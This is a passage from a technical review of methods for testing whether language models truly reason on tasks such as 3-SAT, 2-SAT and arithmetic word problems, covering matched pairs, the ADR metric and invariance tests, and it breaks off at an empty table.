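times as many puzzles. Of the puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have provable queries, and k is about 5.5. Restricting these to an average rule length between 2.65 and 2.75 raises the share to 97.5% and k to 20. With exactly 58 rules as well, the share is 99.1% and k is 55.6. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that it is computationally infeasible to remove all such features jointly.

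This is a serious obstacle for training sets but a much smaller one for tests. A balanced test of 1,000 puzzles would need about 56,000 candidates at k = 55.6, which would take about twelve minutes at the speed reported for a 40-core machine. The bigger difficulty is that nobody can list all the features. A tester can get around this by making a small edit to an existing instance, because the edit leaves nearly every feature almost unchanged, including those nobody thought of.

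For harder problems, the method of producing labels can make the test too easy. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) examines NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. A researcher who needs many labelled examples has to generate them in a way that makes the labels easy to obtain. In the paper's case study, on a problem about database queries, training on such examples was not enough to solve the original task, but the failure did not show up on test examples from the same generator.

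### 3-SAT and the threshold near 4.26

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause contains three variables, any of which may be negated, as in "x or not-y or z", and is true if at least one of its three parts is true. A satisfying assignment sets each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. The clause density of a formula with m clauses and n variables is α = m/n.

A clause on three different variables fails for exactly one of the eight ways to set them, so it rules out an eighth of all assignments. The average number of satisfying assignments for a random formula is therefore

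$$2^n \left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^m = \left[\,2\left(\frac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha}\right]^n,$$

which shrinks towards zero as n grows if α is above 5.19. Most formulas lose their last solution earlier than this, because a few formulas with very many solutions hold the average up. The actual threshold is about 4.26. In large random formulas, nearly all those below it are satisfiable and nearly all those above it are not. This sudden change is called a phase transition. Programs that solve 3-SAT by searching, known as SAT solvers, also take longest near the threshold.

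A rule that answers "satisfiable" whenever the density is below 4.26 is thus almost perfect far from the threshold and close to useless at it. Generating fresh problems doesn't fix this. The benchmark *SATQuest* (2025), for example, uses randomly generated problems and checks the answers with a solver. This protects well against memorized answers, but a model can still use density alone to tell that a random formula with a density of 6 is almost certainly unsatisfiable.

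Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, used the threshold as a test. They gave about 5,000 random formulas with up to ten variables to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. Some prompts showed the formula directly, while others presented it as a puzzle about ordering food for people with different likes and dislikes. In the main version, the model had to produce a witness (an assignment that satisfies the formula) or declare that none exists.

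All the models did well at low and high densities and worse in between. Most fell to about 10% near the threshold, but R1 did better there than the other models did on easy formulas. Hazra and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models struggle without statistical shortcuts. They suggest that models may, for example, associate long inputs with unsatisfiable formulas.

The drop alone can't establish this. A model that searched correctly but gave up after a fixed number of steps would also fail most often near the threshold, where the search is longest. A model that did no searching could also produce the high, then low, then high accuracy by guessing an assignment at low density and declaring that none exists at high density. With ten variables, a random assignment satisfies a formula with ten clauses about 26% of the time, and one with 42 clauses about 0.4% of the time.

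A more informative comparison uses only satisfiable formulas and sorts them by the share of assignments that satisfy them. The other models did better when that share was large, as they would if they were guessing. R1's accuracy stayed about the same, so R1 was not just solving the formulas with many solutions.

Hazra and colleagues also read and annotated R1's written reasoning, which looks a lot like a search. R1 assigns a value to a variable and works out the consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back to an earlier choice and tries the other value. It often starts with the variables that appear most frequently, as many SAT solvers do. GPT-4o makes greedy choices and doesn't go back. Hazra and colleagues infer from these differences and the accuracy results that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

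R1's mistakes fit that description fairly well. It sometimes stopped before exploring every branch, dropped one clause out of 48, or treated a variable as still assigned after undoing the choice. These are errors in carrying out a search, whereas a rule based on density would give wrong answers that vary with density. This evidence is limited because the traces are only a set of examples, the written steps may not match what determined the answer, and ten variables allow only 1,024 assignments. R1's search was also less orderly on the food puzzles than on bare formulas, so what it had learned depended partly on the format.

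### Changing the answer without changing the statistics

A matched pair is two nearly identical instances with different correct answers. In the yes-or-no version of the non-adjacent sum, [0.6, 0.7, 0.5] reaches 1.1, so the answer is "yes". Moving 0.2 from the first number to the second gives [0.4, 0.9, 0.5], which reaches only 0.9, so the answer is "no". Both lists have three numbers and a total of 1.8, so any rule based on length or total gives the same answer for both and is wrong on one. The greedy rule gets 0.7 for the first list and 0.9 for the second, so it answers "no" to both and is wrong on the first.

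A pair that matches on more statistics isn't always a better test. The lists [0.2, 0.9, 0.7] and [0.9, 0.2, 0.7] contain the same numbers in a different order and have best sums of 0.9 and 1.6. Any statistic that ignores order is the same for both lists, but the greedy rule is right on both. To detect a model that follows the greedy rule, a pair has to include at least one instance that the rule gets wrong.

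*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) applied matched pairs to 3-SAT. The 12 models tested included GPT-5, o1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, several Claude models and older systems such as GPT-3.5. The tests began with ordinary random formulas of 75 variables, 320 at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of density, so their accuracy was close to 100% at a density of 3.5, where nearly every formula is satisfiable, and fell towards zero from 5.0 upwards. GPT-5 gave fewer "satisfiable" answers as density rose, but the change was gradual and came too late. The models were also asked to report how many decisions and backtracking steps they had made. These counts did not peak near the threshold as a solver's do, although a model's count of its own steps is not very reliable evidence either way.

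The bias towards "satisfiable" appears elsewhere. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) reports that, at the difficulty levels the paper calls "frontier", Llama3-70B was right on 52.6% of satisfiable formulas and 15.9% of unsatisfiable ones. On the unsatisfiable formulas, it claimed a solution 80% of the time.

In their next experiment, Zhang, Chen and Chen used only unsatisfiable formulas with densities from 3.5 to 4.0, where the density suggests the opposite answer. Accuracy fell sharply from 25 variables on, but less sharply for the reasoning models. A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score 100% on this test, which is the weakness of the design.

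The matched pairs avoid this problem by pairing each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differs by a single edit. A program first tried flipping one literal, which means negating a variable in one clause or removing its negation. If that failed, it tried replacing a literal with one that uses another variable, and finally deleting a clause. It stopped as soon as MiniSat, a SAT solver, found the edited formula satisfiable. Every formula could be made satisfiable in one of these three ways, and none of the edits changes the density by more than 1/n, where n is the number of variables.

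### The Accurate Differentiation Rate

Zhang, Chen and Chen score a model by the share of pairs on which it gets both formulas right, which they call the Accurate Differentiation Rate, or ADR:

$$\text{ADR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i B_i.$$

Here M is the number of pairs, $A_i$ is 1 if the model is right on the satisfiable formula of pair i and 0 otherwise, and $B_i$ is the same for the unsatisfiable formula. If $r_S$ and $r_U$ are the model's accuracies on the satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, then

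$$\max(0,\; r_S + r_U - 1) \;\le\; \text{ADR} \;\le\; \min(r_S, r_U).$$

The upper bound holds because a model can't get both formulas in a pair right more often than it gets either one right. A model reaches the lower bound when it never gets both formulas in a pair wrong, because its errors are then spread over as many pairs as possible. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an ordinary accuracy of 0.5 but an ADR of 0. A model that is right on every satisfiable formula and on 60% of the unsatisfiable ones has an accuracy of 0.8 and an ADR of 0.6.

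What would a model score if it couldn't detect the edit at all? Suppose it answers "satisfiable" with probability q, independently for the two formulas. It is right on the satisfiable one with probability q and on the other with probability 1 − q, so

$$\text{ADR} = q(1-q) \le \frac{1}{4}.$$

The limit still holds if q varies from pair to pair. A model could use the density, the length and everything else that the two formulas share, but its expected ADR could not exceed 0.25 unless its answers depended on the edit.

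At 25 variables and above, the models without extended reasoning typically scored below 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Scores this low are not evidence of reasoning. Differences between them may only reflect how strongly each model prefers one answer, since a model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0 but is no worse at telling the formulas apart than one that guesses at random.

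Ordinary accuracy on the pairs helps to interpret such scores. If W is the share of pairs on which the model gets both formulas wrong, then

$$\text{ADR} - W = r_S + r_U - 1 = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1.$$

Zhang, Chen and Chen report that the accuracy of every model except GPT-5 was close to 0.5 on problems with 25 or more variables. At exactly 0.5, ADR equals W, so a model that gets both answers right in 15% of the pairs also gets both wrong in 15%. ADR is useful for exposing one-sided answers, but it should be reported with W or the two separate accuracies.

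GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables was 0.79, far above what coin-flipping could produce on 70 pairs, so its answers clearly depended on the edits. At 50 variables, its score was 0.35, but only about 20% of the runs finished. If unfinished runs had counted as failures, the ADR could not have been above roughly 0.20, so the 0.35 must refer to finished pairs alone. With 70 pairs, as at the other sizes, at most about 14 finished. Coin-flipping would get at least five of 14 pairs right, a score of 0.36 or more, about 26% of the time. The runs that finished may also have been the easier ones. The result at 50 variables therefore shows that GPT-5 usually failed to answer in time, but it is very weak evidence of how well GPT-5 could distinguish the formulas.

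GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT, where each clause has only two parts. 2-SAT has a fast exact algorithm, so a model that follows it doesn't need a long search. GPT-5 kept a high ADR up to 50 variables, while DeepSeek's reasoning model dipped at 25 and Claude Opus 4 failed on almost every pair with more than ten variables. GPT-5's results suggest that much of its difficulty with 3-SAT comes from the length of the search.

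Zhang, Chen and Chen also translated the 3-SAT pairs into a three-dimensional packing problem and into vertex cover. Vertex cover asks for a limited number of points in a network chosen so that every link touches at least one of them. The correct answers stay the same, but GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 on formulas to about 0.27 on vertex cover, barely above what coin-flipping can give. If GPT-5 has a procedure for satisfiability, it could not apply it reliably to the translated problem.

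Across all models, answers to the original and translated versions agreed in 75.3% of cases for vertex cover and 80.2% for packing. Zhang, Chen and Chen take this as evidence of stable decision rules, but a strong bias toward one answer also produces agreement. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs whose two versions share the same correct answer, and gives the agreement expected by chance as q² + (1 − q)², where q is the share of "yes" answers. A model that answers at random, choosing "satisfiable" 90% of the time, would agree with itself in 82% of cases.

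A smaller test used graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that linked points differ. On problems of size 30, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and an ADR of 0.60. The ADR is lower simply because getting two answers right is harder than getting one right. The reported accuracy and recall imply that GPT-5 was right on about 76% of one class and 78% of the other, and multiplying these gives 0.59, close to the ADR. Zhang, Chen and Chen instead present the lower figure as a sign that accuracy overstates the model's ability.

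All of these scores come from models released up to 2025.

### Cues left by the edits

Zhang, Chen and Chen argue that single edits remove superficial cues. These edits do remove most of the information in the density, but they can also introduce new cues.

A small formula shows how a surface statistic can give the answer away. The formula consists of all eight possible clauses that contain each of three variables once, negated or not. Every assignment violates one of these clauses, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Flipping one literal turns its clause into a copy of another, and the assignment that the original clause ruled out now satisfies the formula. A model that answered "satisfiable" when a clause appears twice and "unsatisfiable" otherwise would get both formulas right without considering any assignments.

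The traces are fainter in larger formulas. Deleting a clause always makes the satisfiable formula shorter, but the model gets each formula in a separate prompt, where one missing clause out of nearly a hundred is hard to notice. Flips could leave a slight imbalance between negated and plain variables. Pairs of number lists can have the same problem. If a tester always moves weight from the outer numbers to the middle one, as in the pair above, the "no" list will tend to have the larger maximum.

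To check for remaining cues, the tester can fit a surrogate to the pairs' labels, using features such as repeated clauses, the balance of negations and the number of clauses. Both members of a pair must go into the same set, either fitting or test. If the surrogate does no better than 50% on held-out pairs, the edits have left no cue that it can detect from these features. The tester can also start some pairs from a satisfiable formula and make it unsatisfiable, so that "edited" no longer means "satisfiable".

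Asking for a witness, here a satisfying assignment, also helps. A model that found the repeated clause could answer "satisfiable", but it would still have to produce an assignment, which takes one line of code to check. Zhang, Chen and Chen report that models with higher ADR also gave valid assignments more often. The method works only for "satisfiable" answers, because an unsatisfiable formula generally has no comparably short certificate.

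### Formulas with the same density and different proofs

Two unsatisfiable formulas with the same clause density can still differ in difficulty. Researchers often measure this difficulty by the length of the shortest proof of unsatisfiability in resolution, a system whose only rule derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not-x or B". A proof is complete when it reaches an empty clause. The best-known solvers build such proofs as they search.

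Tseitin formulas let researchers vary the length of the proof while keeping the density nearly fixed. Each formula is built from a network in which every link is a variable that can be 0 or 1 and every point is labeled odd or even. The links that meet at a point must have a sum that matches its label. Adding up the sums at all the points counts every link twice, so the total must be even. The requirements therefore contradict each other if an odd number of points are labeled odd, as in a triangle with all three points labeled odd.

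The contradiction appears only when all the requirements are considered together. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) attributes the difficulty of these formulas, for both solvers and language models, to this property.

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, compared Tseitin formulas built on different kinds of network but with the same number of clauses. Some kinds were still substantially harder for models than others. Overall accuracy also often hid a strong bias towards one label. The number of clauses alone therefore doesn't explain the models' errors, but the comparison didn't control for the number of variables, input length or clause length.

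Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, controlled these more tightly. He compared ladders, which are long, narrow networks, with expanders, in which every group of points has many links to the rest. For expanders, the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the size of the network. For ladders, it grows much more slowly. The longest clauses have three parts in both, and the densities nearly match. As a practical measure, Verma counted how many contradictions the solver Glucose ran into before finishing. His table of accuracies, with the median Glucose count at around 24 variables added, comes to this:

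| Formulas | Label | Glucose count | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 113 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 33 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Random, density about 6 | Unsatisfiable | 11 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Random, density about 3 | Satisfiable | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Difficulty for solvers didn't consistently carry over to the models. Ladders are easier than expanders for solvers, and Llama 3.3 and Mistral scored 20 and 17 points higher on them, but Llama 4 scored 32 points lower. The average gap across the three models was 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. Density didn't predict the errors either. If high density prompted the models to answer "unsatisfiable", the dense random formulas should have been the easiest of the unsatisfiable ones, but Llama 4 got none of them right and Mistral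 almost none. Mistral's score in the last row is low mostly because it gave no verdict on 58% of those formulas.

Verma emphasizes that the Glucose counts for expanders and ladders differ by a factor of up to 51. That figure is for formulas with about 60 variables. The models received formulas with only 12 to 30 variables, and between 12 and 24 the ratio is about 3.5. At that size, differences between models could easily hide a modest effect of proof length, so the experiment is weaker evidence against such an effect than the 51-fold figure suggests. Verma acknowledges the size limit, which he chose because accuracy on larger formulas gets too low to compare.

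He also measured how much the models wrote, since a model that searches should write more when the search is longer. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a reasoning model, wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the reverse of the prediction. With a larger token limit and larger formulas, the order switched, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the dense random formulas, the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, every Nemotron answer hit the smaller token limit.

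A model could still be following an algorithm, because resolution is only one way to solve these formulas. Someone who recognizes the odd and even requirements can solve them as equations, which is fast on both ladders and expanders. A model that did this would show no gap between the two.

In another control, Verma tested whether a formula's appearance affects the model's answer. The pigeonhole problem, which asks to fit n + 1 pigeons into n holes with no two sharing, produces well-known unsatisfiable formulas. Verma made satisfiable formulas that resemble them and compared them with random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. Llama 3.3 wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" on 18.8% of the lookalikes and 2.1% of the random formulas. For Llama 4, the difference was only 2.1 points. Llama 3.3 may have been reacting to a familiar pattern, but the test does not show which feature of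 the lookalikes misled it.

All of Verma's Tseitin formulas are unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them depends heavily on how readily it answers "unsatisfiable". Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) built a 2-SAT benchmark in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* that includes both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas and lets the tester adjust the structure that decides satisfiability, such as the size of the contradiction.

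Tseitin formulas could supply matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable instances. If the network is connected, changing the requirement at one point of an unsatisfiable formula from odd to even makes it satisfiable. When three links meet at every point, this changes one sign in each of four clauses. The number of clauses and their lengths stay the same, and each variable still appears equally often with and without a negation. The number of clauses without any negation still gives the answer away, because it equals the number of points that require an odd sum, and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when that number is odd. But a model that checked whether this count was odd would be right on every formula in this family, so it would be using a correct algorithm for the family.

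## Reordering, renaming and rescaling the input

A tester can change much of the input while keeping the correct answer the same or changing it in a known way, whereas a matched pair changes the correct answer and little else. Reversing [3, 5, 4] gives [4, 5, 3], and the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers is still 7 because the same numbers are adjacent. Multiplying every number by 10 gives [30, 50, 40] and raises that sum to 70.

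Write g for the function that gives the correct answer and T for a change to the input. The function is invariant under T if, for every input x,

$$g(T(x)) = g(x),$$

and equivariant if

$$g(T(x)) = T'(g(x)),$$

where T′ is a known change to the answer. The best non-adjacent sum is invariant under reversal and equivariant under rescaling, where T′ multiplies the answer by the same factor. A test of this kind doesn't need an answer key. If a model returns 7 for a list and 6 for its reverse, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester knows this without solving either list.

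### Which changes are valid

Reversing [3, 5, 4] leaves the best sum unchanged, but moving the 5 to the front raises it from 7 to 9, because the 5 and the 4 are no longer neighbours and can both be chosen. Subtracting 3 from every number in the original list gives [0, 2, 1], which changes the best choice from the two end numbers to the middle one. The differences between the numbers stay the same, but a choice of two numbers loses 6 while a choice of one loses only 3. In subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers add up to a given target, position doesn't matter, so any reordering is valid.

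The tester therefore has to work out which changes are valid for each task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a test of models that predict people's choices. The test shuffles the earlier trials 50 times and measures how much the predicted probabilities vary. In one experiment, the order of earlier trials is irrelevant to the current judgement, so the predictions should stay the same. In another, each offer depended on the person's previous answer, so a shuffled sequence could never have happened and a good model's predictions should change.

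Reordering the inputs can change the meaning of some questions in a dataset but not others. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, reordered the inputs to 18 models that accept both text and images. They had to exclude 52 of the 70 questions in one dataset because these referred to an image by its position.

### Order sensitivity and scale sensitivity

Let $y_{ir}$ be the model's answer to instance i in its r-th valid order. Order sensitivity is the variance of the answers across orders of the same instance, averaged over instances and divided by the total variance of all the answers:

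$$S = \frac{\text{mean}_i\,[\text{Var}_r(y_{ir})]}{\text{Var}(y)}.$$

For the non-adjacent sum, only the original order and its reverse are valid for every list, so the variance for one list is half the squared difference between the two answers.

A rule that adds the first number and every second number after it returns a + c on [a, b, c, d] and d + b on the reversed list. If the numbers are random and independent, these two sums are unrelated, and S is 1. On lists of three numbers, the rule returns a + c in both directions, so S is 0 and the test doesn't detect the rule.

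Random error also raises S. The earlier model that finds the best sum on lists of three and then adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.2 has an S of 0.23, although it ignores order. Repeating each prompt unchanged also gives 0.23. The tester should subtract the value for unchanged prompts from S, which leaves zero here.

For answers that are categories, Paruchuri and colleagues use a flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes at least once over six orderings. The best of their models, Gemini-Pro 3.1, flipped on 13.4% of questions in May 2026. Because one different answer in six counts as a flip, a chance of about 2.4% per ordering would produce the same rate if each ordering changed the answer independently. As a control, they subtract the flip rate for six identical prompts, but they ran this control on only two Gemini models. In those models, reordering still caused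 substantially more flips than repetition did.

Average accuracy can hide how often a model changes its answers when the input is reordered. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions about images changed the accuracy of the open-weight models by at most 1.3 points. But even the most consistent of them chose the same answer across three random orders on only about 80% of the questions.

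Reordering the input can change a model's answers even when its accuracy is very high. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (Hergert, Berend et al., 2025) tested seven models on whether a small set contains a given item, using every ordering of sets with up to four members. Over more than 60 million prompts, accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%. Llama 3.3 70B correctly denied that "East" belongs to a set listed as Hearts, Clubs, Spades, but got it wrong when Spades came before Clubs. The share of questions with inconsistent answers was much higher than the error rate, because a single wrong answer across the 24 orderings of a four-member set makes the question inconsistent but is an error rate of only about 4%.

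Scale sensitivity is the slope b in

$$\log y = a + b \log k,$$

where k is the factor that multiplies every number in the list. It should be 1. A model that answers 7, 70 and 500 when k is 1, 10 and 100 has a slope of 0.93. The slope means little without the accuracy, since a model that always doubled the correct sum would also have a slope of exactly 1.

The greedy rule wrongly returns 5 for [3, 5, 4], 5 for the reversed list and 50 for the rescaled one, but it passes both tests because its order sensitivity is 0 and its slope is 1. Its choices depend only on which numbers are larger and which are neighbours, and neither reversing the list nor multiplying it by a positive number changes that. A model that answers "satisfiable" to every formula also passes every reordering test. Passing therefore rules out only heuristics that depend on order or scale. A failure larger than the noise does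 show that the model gets some answers on the task wrong.

A correct algorithm can store different intermediate values for a list and its reverse. The left-to-right sweep, for example, stores 3, 5, 7 for [3, 5, 4] but 4, 5, 7 for its reverse. *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports that more accurate models distinguished orderings more clearly in their internal activity, though on the deepest problems the link was inconclusive after accounting for model size.

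### Clause order and filler in 2-SAT

The most thorough use of these tests on a combinatorial task is the 2-SAT study by Es-sebbani and colleagues. In 2-SAT, a clause such as "x or y" is equivalent to two implications: if x is false then y is true, and if y is false then x is true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when these implications lead from some variable being true to it being false, and back again. The smallest version of their unsatisfiable construction with an intermediate variable in each direction is "not-x or y", "not-y or not-x", "x or z", "not-z or x".

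The main experiments use four generators:

| Generator | Satisfiable? | How it builds a formula |
|---|---|---|
| ImplicationCycle | No | Implications run from one literal to its negation and back |
| EquivalenceCore | Yes | Every other variable must equal one of a set of free variables, or its opposite |
| Backbone | Yes | Pairs such as "x or a" and "x or not-a" force some variables; the remaining clauses are all plain or all negated |
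| MonoBridge | Yes | One block has only plain variables, another only negated ones, and a single clause links them |

A fifth generator joins a formula to a copy of itself with new variable names. Es-sebbani and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with about 15 to 120 billion parameters. For each setting, they generated ten formulas and wrote each one in six fixed wordings, such as rules about which doors are open or who belongs to which team.

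To test the effect of clause order, they gave four of the models formulas with the clauses in the generator's original order and in a randomly shuffled order. The difference was statistically significant for every generator, though weaker for ImplicationCycle. They did not rerun identical prompts, so the test gives no estimate of how often the answer to a single formula depends on the order. The shift in the averages is still good evidence of an order effect, because random errors should hurt both orders equally on average.

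Lower accuracy on ImplicationCycle after shuffling would be compatible with a correct procedure. In the original order, each clause leads to the next. After shuffling, a model that follows the chain correctly has to search the text for every link, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. The result on EquivalenceCore is harder to explain this way, because shuffling made those problems easier. Es-sebbani and colleagues suggest that neighbouring clauses had formed misleading local patterns, which led the models to commit too early to a wrong structure. Moving only the linking clause in MonoBridge had no significant effect, and they note that many models first restate the problem as an unordered set of constraints.

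The filler test adds clauses that use new variables and can't affect satisfiability. Filler lowered accuracy on the three satisfiable families when the core stayed the same size. Any longer prompt might lower accuracy, so Es-sebbani and colleagues also compared prompts with the same total number of clauses. For EquivalenceCore, a core of 20 clauses with 30 filler clauses could be easier than a core of 50 clauses, so length alone can't explain why the larger core was harder.

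### Correct verdicts without valid witnesses

For satisfiable formulas, the models also had to supply a witness, which a program checked against every clause. In the results below, the first number in each pair is the percentage of correct verdicts and the second is the percentage of valid witnesses.

| Formulas | Clauses | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquivalenceCore | 10 | 100.0 / 1.7 | 100.0 / 91.7 | 100.0 / 83.3 |
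| EquivalenceCore | 50 | 93.3 / 0.0 | 98.3 / 8.3 | 100.0 / 8.3 |
| Backbone | 100 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 98.3 / 73.3 | 100.0 / 83.3 |
| MonoBridge | 200 | 98.3 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 16.7 | 73.3 / 23.3 |

Llama's verdicts are nearly useless, because it also answered "satisfiable" on 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas. In an EquivalenceCore formula with ten clauses, the free variables determine five others, so a random assignment satisfies the formula with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Llama gave a satisfying assignment on one of 60 prompts (1.7%), which is no better than guessing.

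At 50 clauses, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS each scored 8.3%, or five valid witnesses in 60. This can't be luck, because a random assignment would get all 25 ties right only about once in 33 million tries. A model that got each tie right 90.5% of the time would produce a valid witness in about 8.3% of cases, so a low witness rate can come from occasional errors in a sound method.

A tester can separate guessing from slips by counting the clauses that each failed witness satisfies. Random assignments satisfy 75% of two-part clauses on average. The model that gets 90.5% of its ties right would satisfy about 95% of the clauses, because a wrong tie breaks only one of its two clauses.

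Which clause fails can also identify a heuristic. Suppose a model gives each variable the sign it has most often in the formula. On MonoBridge, this satisfies both blocks but usually fails the linking clause, which is satisfied only if one of its two variables takes its less common sign. Witnesses that repeatedly fail only that clause would be good evidence that the model uses this rule.

Some failures come from output limits rather than logic. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit in 30.5% of runs, which were scored as wrong. GPT-OSS never reached its limit, so its low witness rates need another explanation.

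### Changing names and content

A correct procedure for 2-SAT shouldn't depend on whether the variables are called A and B or are doors in a building. Es-sebbani and colleagues list renaming among their changes but don't report its effect separately. Accuracy was similar across their six wordings, which use different names and situations. In another test, they added a copy of a 50-clause Backbone formula to the original, with new variable names. The result was about as hard for the models as 100 distinct clauses, so they apparently didn't recognize the second half as a copy.

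Renaming alone can change the accuracy of smaller networks. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a network that learns from study items which words stand for which colours and rules. Its accuracy depended on which words were paired with which colours, and it did worse, for example, when yellow was held out.

Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) make the strongest claim about large models in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*. They asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to count the items in a list. Each list held unique items of one kind (addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols), separated by vertical bars. There were 80 lists for each kind, ranging from about ten items to several hundred.

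The semantic gap is a model's accuracy on its best kind of item minus its accuracy on its worst. It was 0.41 for o3, 0.24 for Claude, 0.14 for DeepSeek and 0.06 for Kimi, so the paper's headline figure of over 40% comes from o3 alone. Some gap would appear even if content made no difference, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of six noisy scores. With 80 lists per kind, chance alone would produce an average gap of up to about 0.14, so the results for DeepSeek and Kimi are no evidence of an effect.

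Ríos-García and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations for the gap:

- **Token count.** Making all the lists equally long in tokens left gaps above 0.25 for every model. But a chemical name averages 41 tokens and a symbol about 3, so 1,000 tokens hold around 24 chemicals or hundreds of symbols. This control equalizes the length of the text at the cost of making the counting task very unequal.
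- **Item boundaries.** Putting tags around each item left o3's gap at 0.41 and Claude's at 0.25. This is good evidence that the models weren't simply failing to see where one item ends and the next begins.
- **Meaning.** Shuffling the tokens inside each item destroys most of its meaning. When the prompt also named the separator, the results barely changed.

The last of these results is evidence against the paper's title. If nonsense made from the tokens of chemical names is about as hard to count as real chemical names, the models are probably reacting to the tokens rather than their meaning. Whatever the cause, o3's counting still depends on something that shouldn't affect it.

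The wrong answers suggest that the models were estimating. In early trials, more than half of each model's wrong counts were multiples of ten. If a model had counted item by item and made occasional mistakes, only about a tenth of its wrong counts would be multiples of ten.

### New numbers in the same word problem

Rescaling multiplies every number by the same factor. *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) instead gave each number in a word problem its own new value and recomputed the answer. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The formula is n + n/d, with n = 48 and d = 2. If n is changed to 30 and d to 5, she sells a fifth as many clips in May as in April, and the total is 36.

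A language model, GPT-OSS 120B, extracted the formula and proposed the new values and edits. A program then calculated the answer, applied the edits and checked the result. The method avoided large numbers, so longer arithmetic is unlikely to explain the errors. These were the accuracies, in percent, on three sets of school arithmetic problems:

| Model | Original GSM8K | Changed GSM8K | Changed MAWPS | Changed MultiArith |
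|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 31B | 81.35 | 74.18 | 98.25 | 98.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 82.95 | 80.60 | 96.62 | 98.25 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.25 | 87.84 | 98.81 | 100.00 |

Barker and colleagues report drops on GSM8K of 25.8 points for Gemma4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. They measure all three drops from a baseline of 100%, because they changed only problems that GPT-OSS had originally solved. That baseline is too high for the other two models. Gemma4 solved 1,627 of the original problems, so it solved at most 86.3% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. If the 732 problems that passed the checks are typical of those 1,885, Gemma4's actual drop is at most about 12 points. The same calculation gives a drop of at most about 7 points for DeepSeek-R1.

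Even GPT-OSS might not score 100% on an exact repeat, because some of its original answers may have been lucky. If p is its chance of solving a given problem, its expected accuracy on a second attempt at the problems it solved is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} \ge E[p] = 94.25\%.$$

Luck can thus explain at most 5.75 of the 12.2 points, again if the surviving problems are typical. Rerunning the original problems would have shown how much it does explain. Some of the remaining errors could also come from faulty edits, since the checks were mostly automatic and rejected 61% of the GSM8K problems. A general reliance on memorized numbers is unlikely, given the near-perfect scores on MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more regular.

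### Failures of reading

A model can run the right procedure on the wrong input. If it misreads [3, 5, 4] as [3, 5, 5] and answers 8, the answer is wrong for the list in the prompt but correct for the list it read. The tester can ask the model to copy the list before solving it, then score the answer against both versions. The copy may not match what the model actually used, but frequent copying errors suggest that the procedure may not be at fault.

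Tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, is a common source of such errors. A short number may be one token while a longer one is several, so rescaling can change how the list is split. The tester can write the same numbers another way, for instance with spaces between the digits, and see whether the errors remain.

Longer numbers are harder to add and compare. Doubling [12, 20, 16] gives [24, 40, 32], which changes the scale without adding digits. If the test needs a factor of 1,000, the tester can check separately whether the model can add and compare numbers of that size. If the model does both reliably but still picks the wrong numbers, the error is in how it carries out the procedure.

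When a change makes the prompt longer, the natural control is to add irrelevant text of the same length instead. The token-matched counting lists show that length has to be matched without changing the amount of work. The 2-SAT filler clauses do this because they leave the core unchanged.

Notation can matter more than names. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 677 pairs of GSM8K problems. In about half of the pairs they changed the characters' names, and in the rest they changed how the numbers were written, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The percentages of pairs on which a correct answer became wrong were:

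| Model | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|
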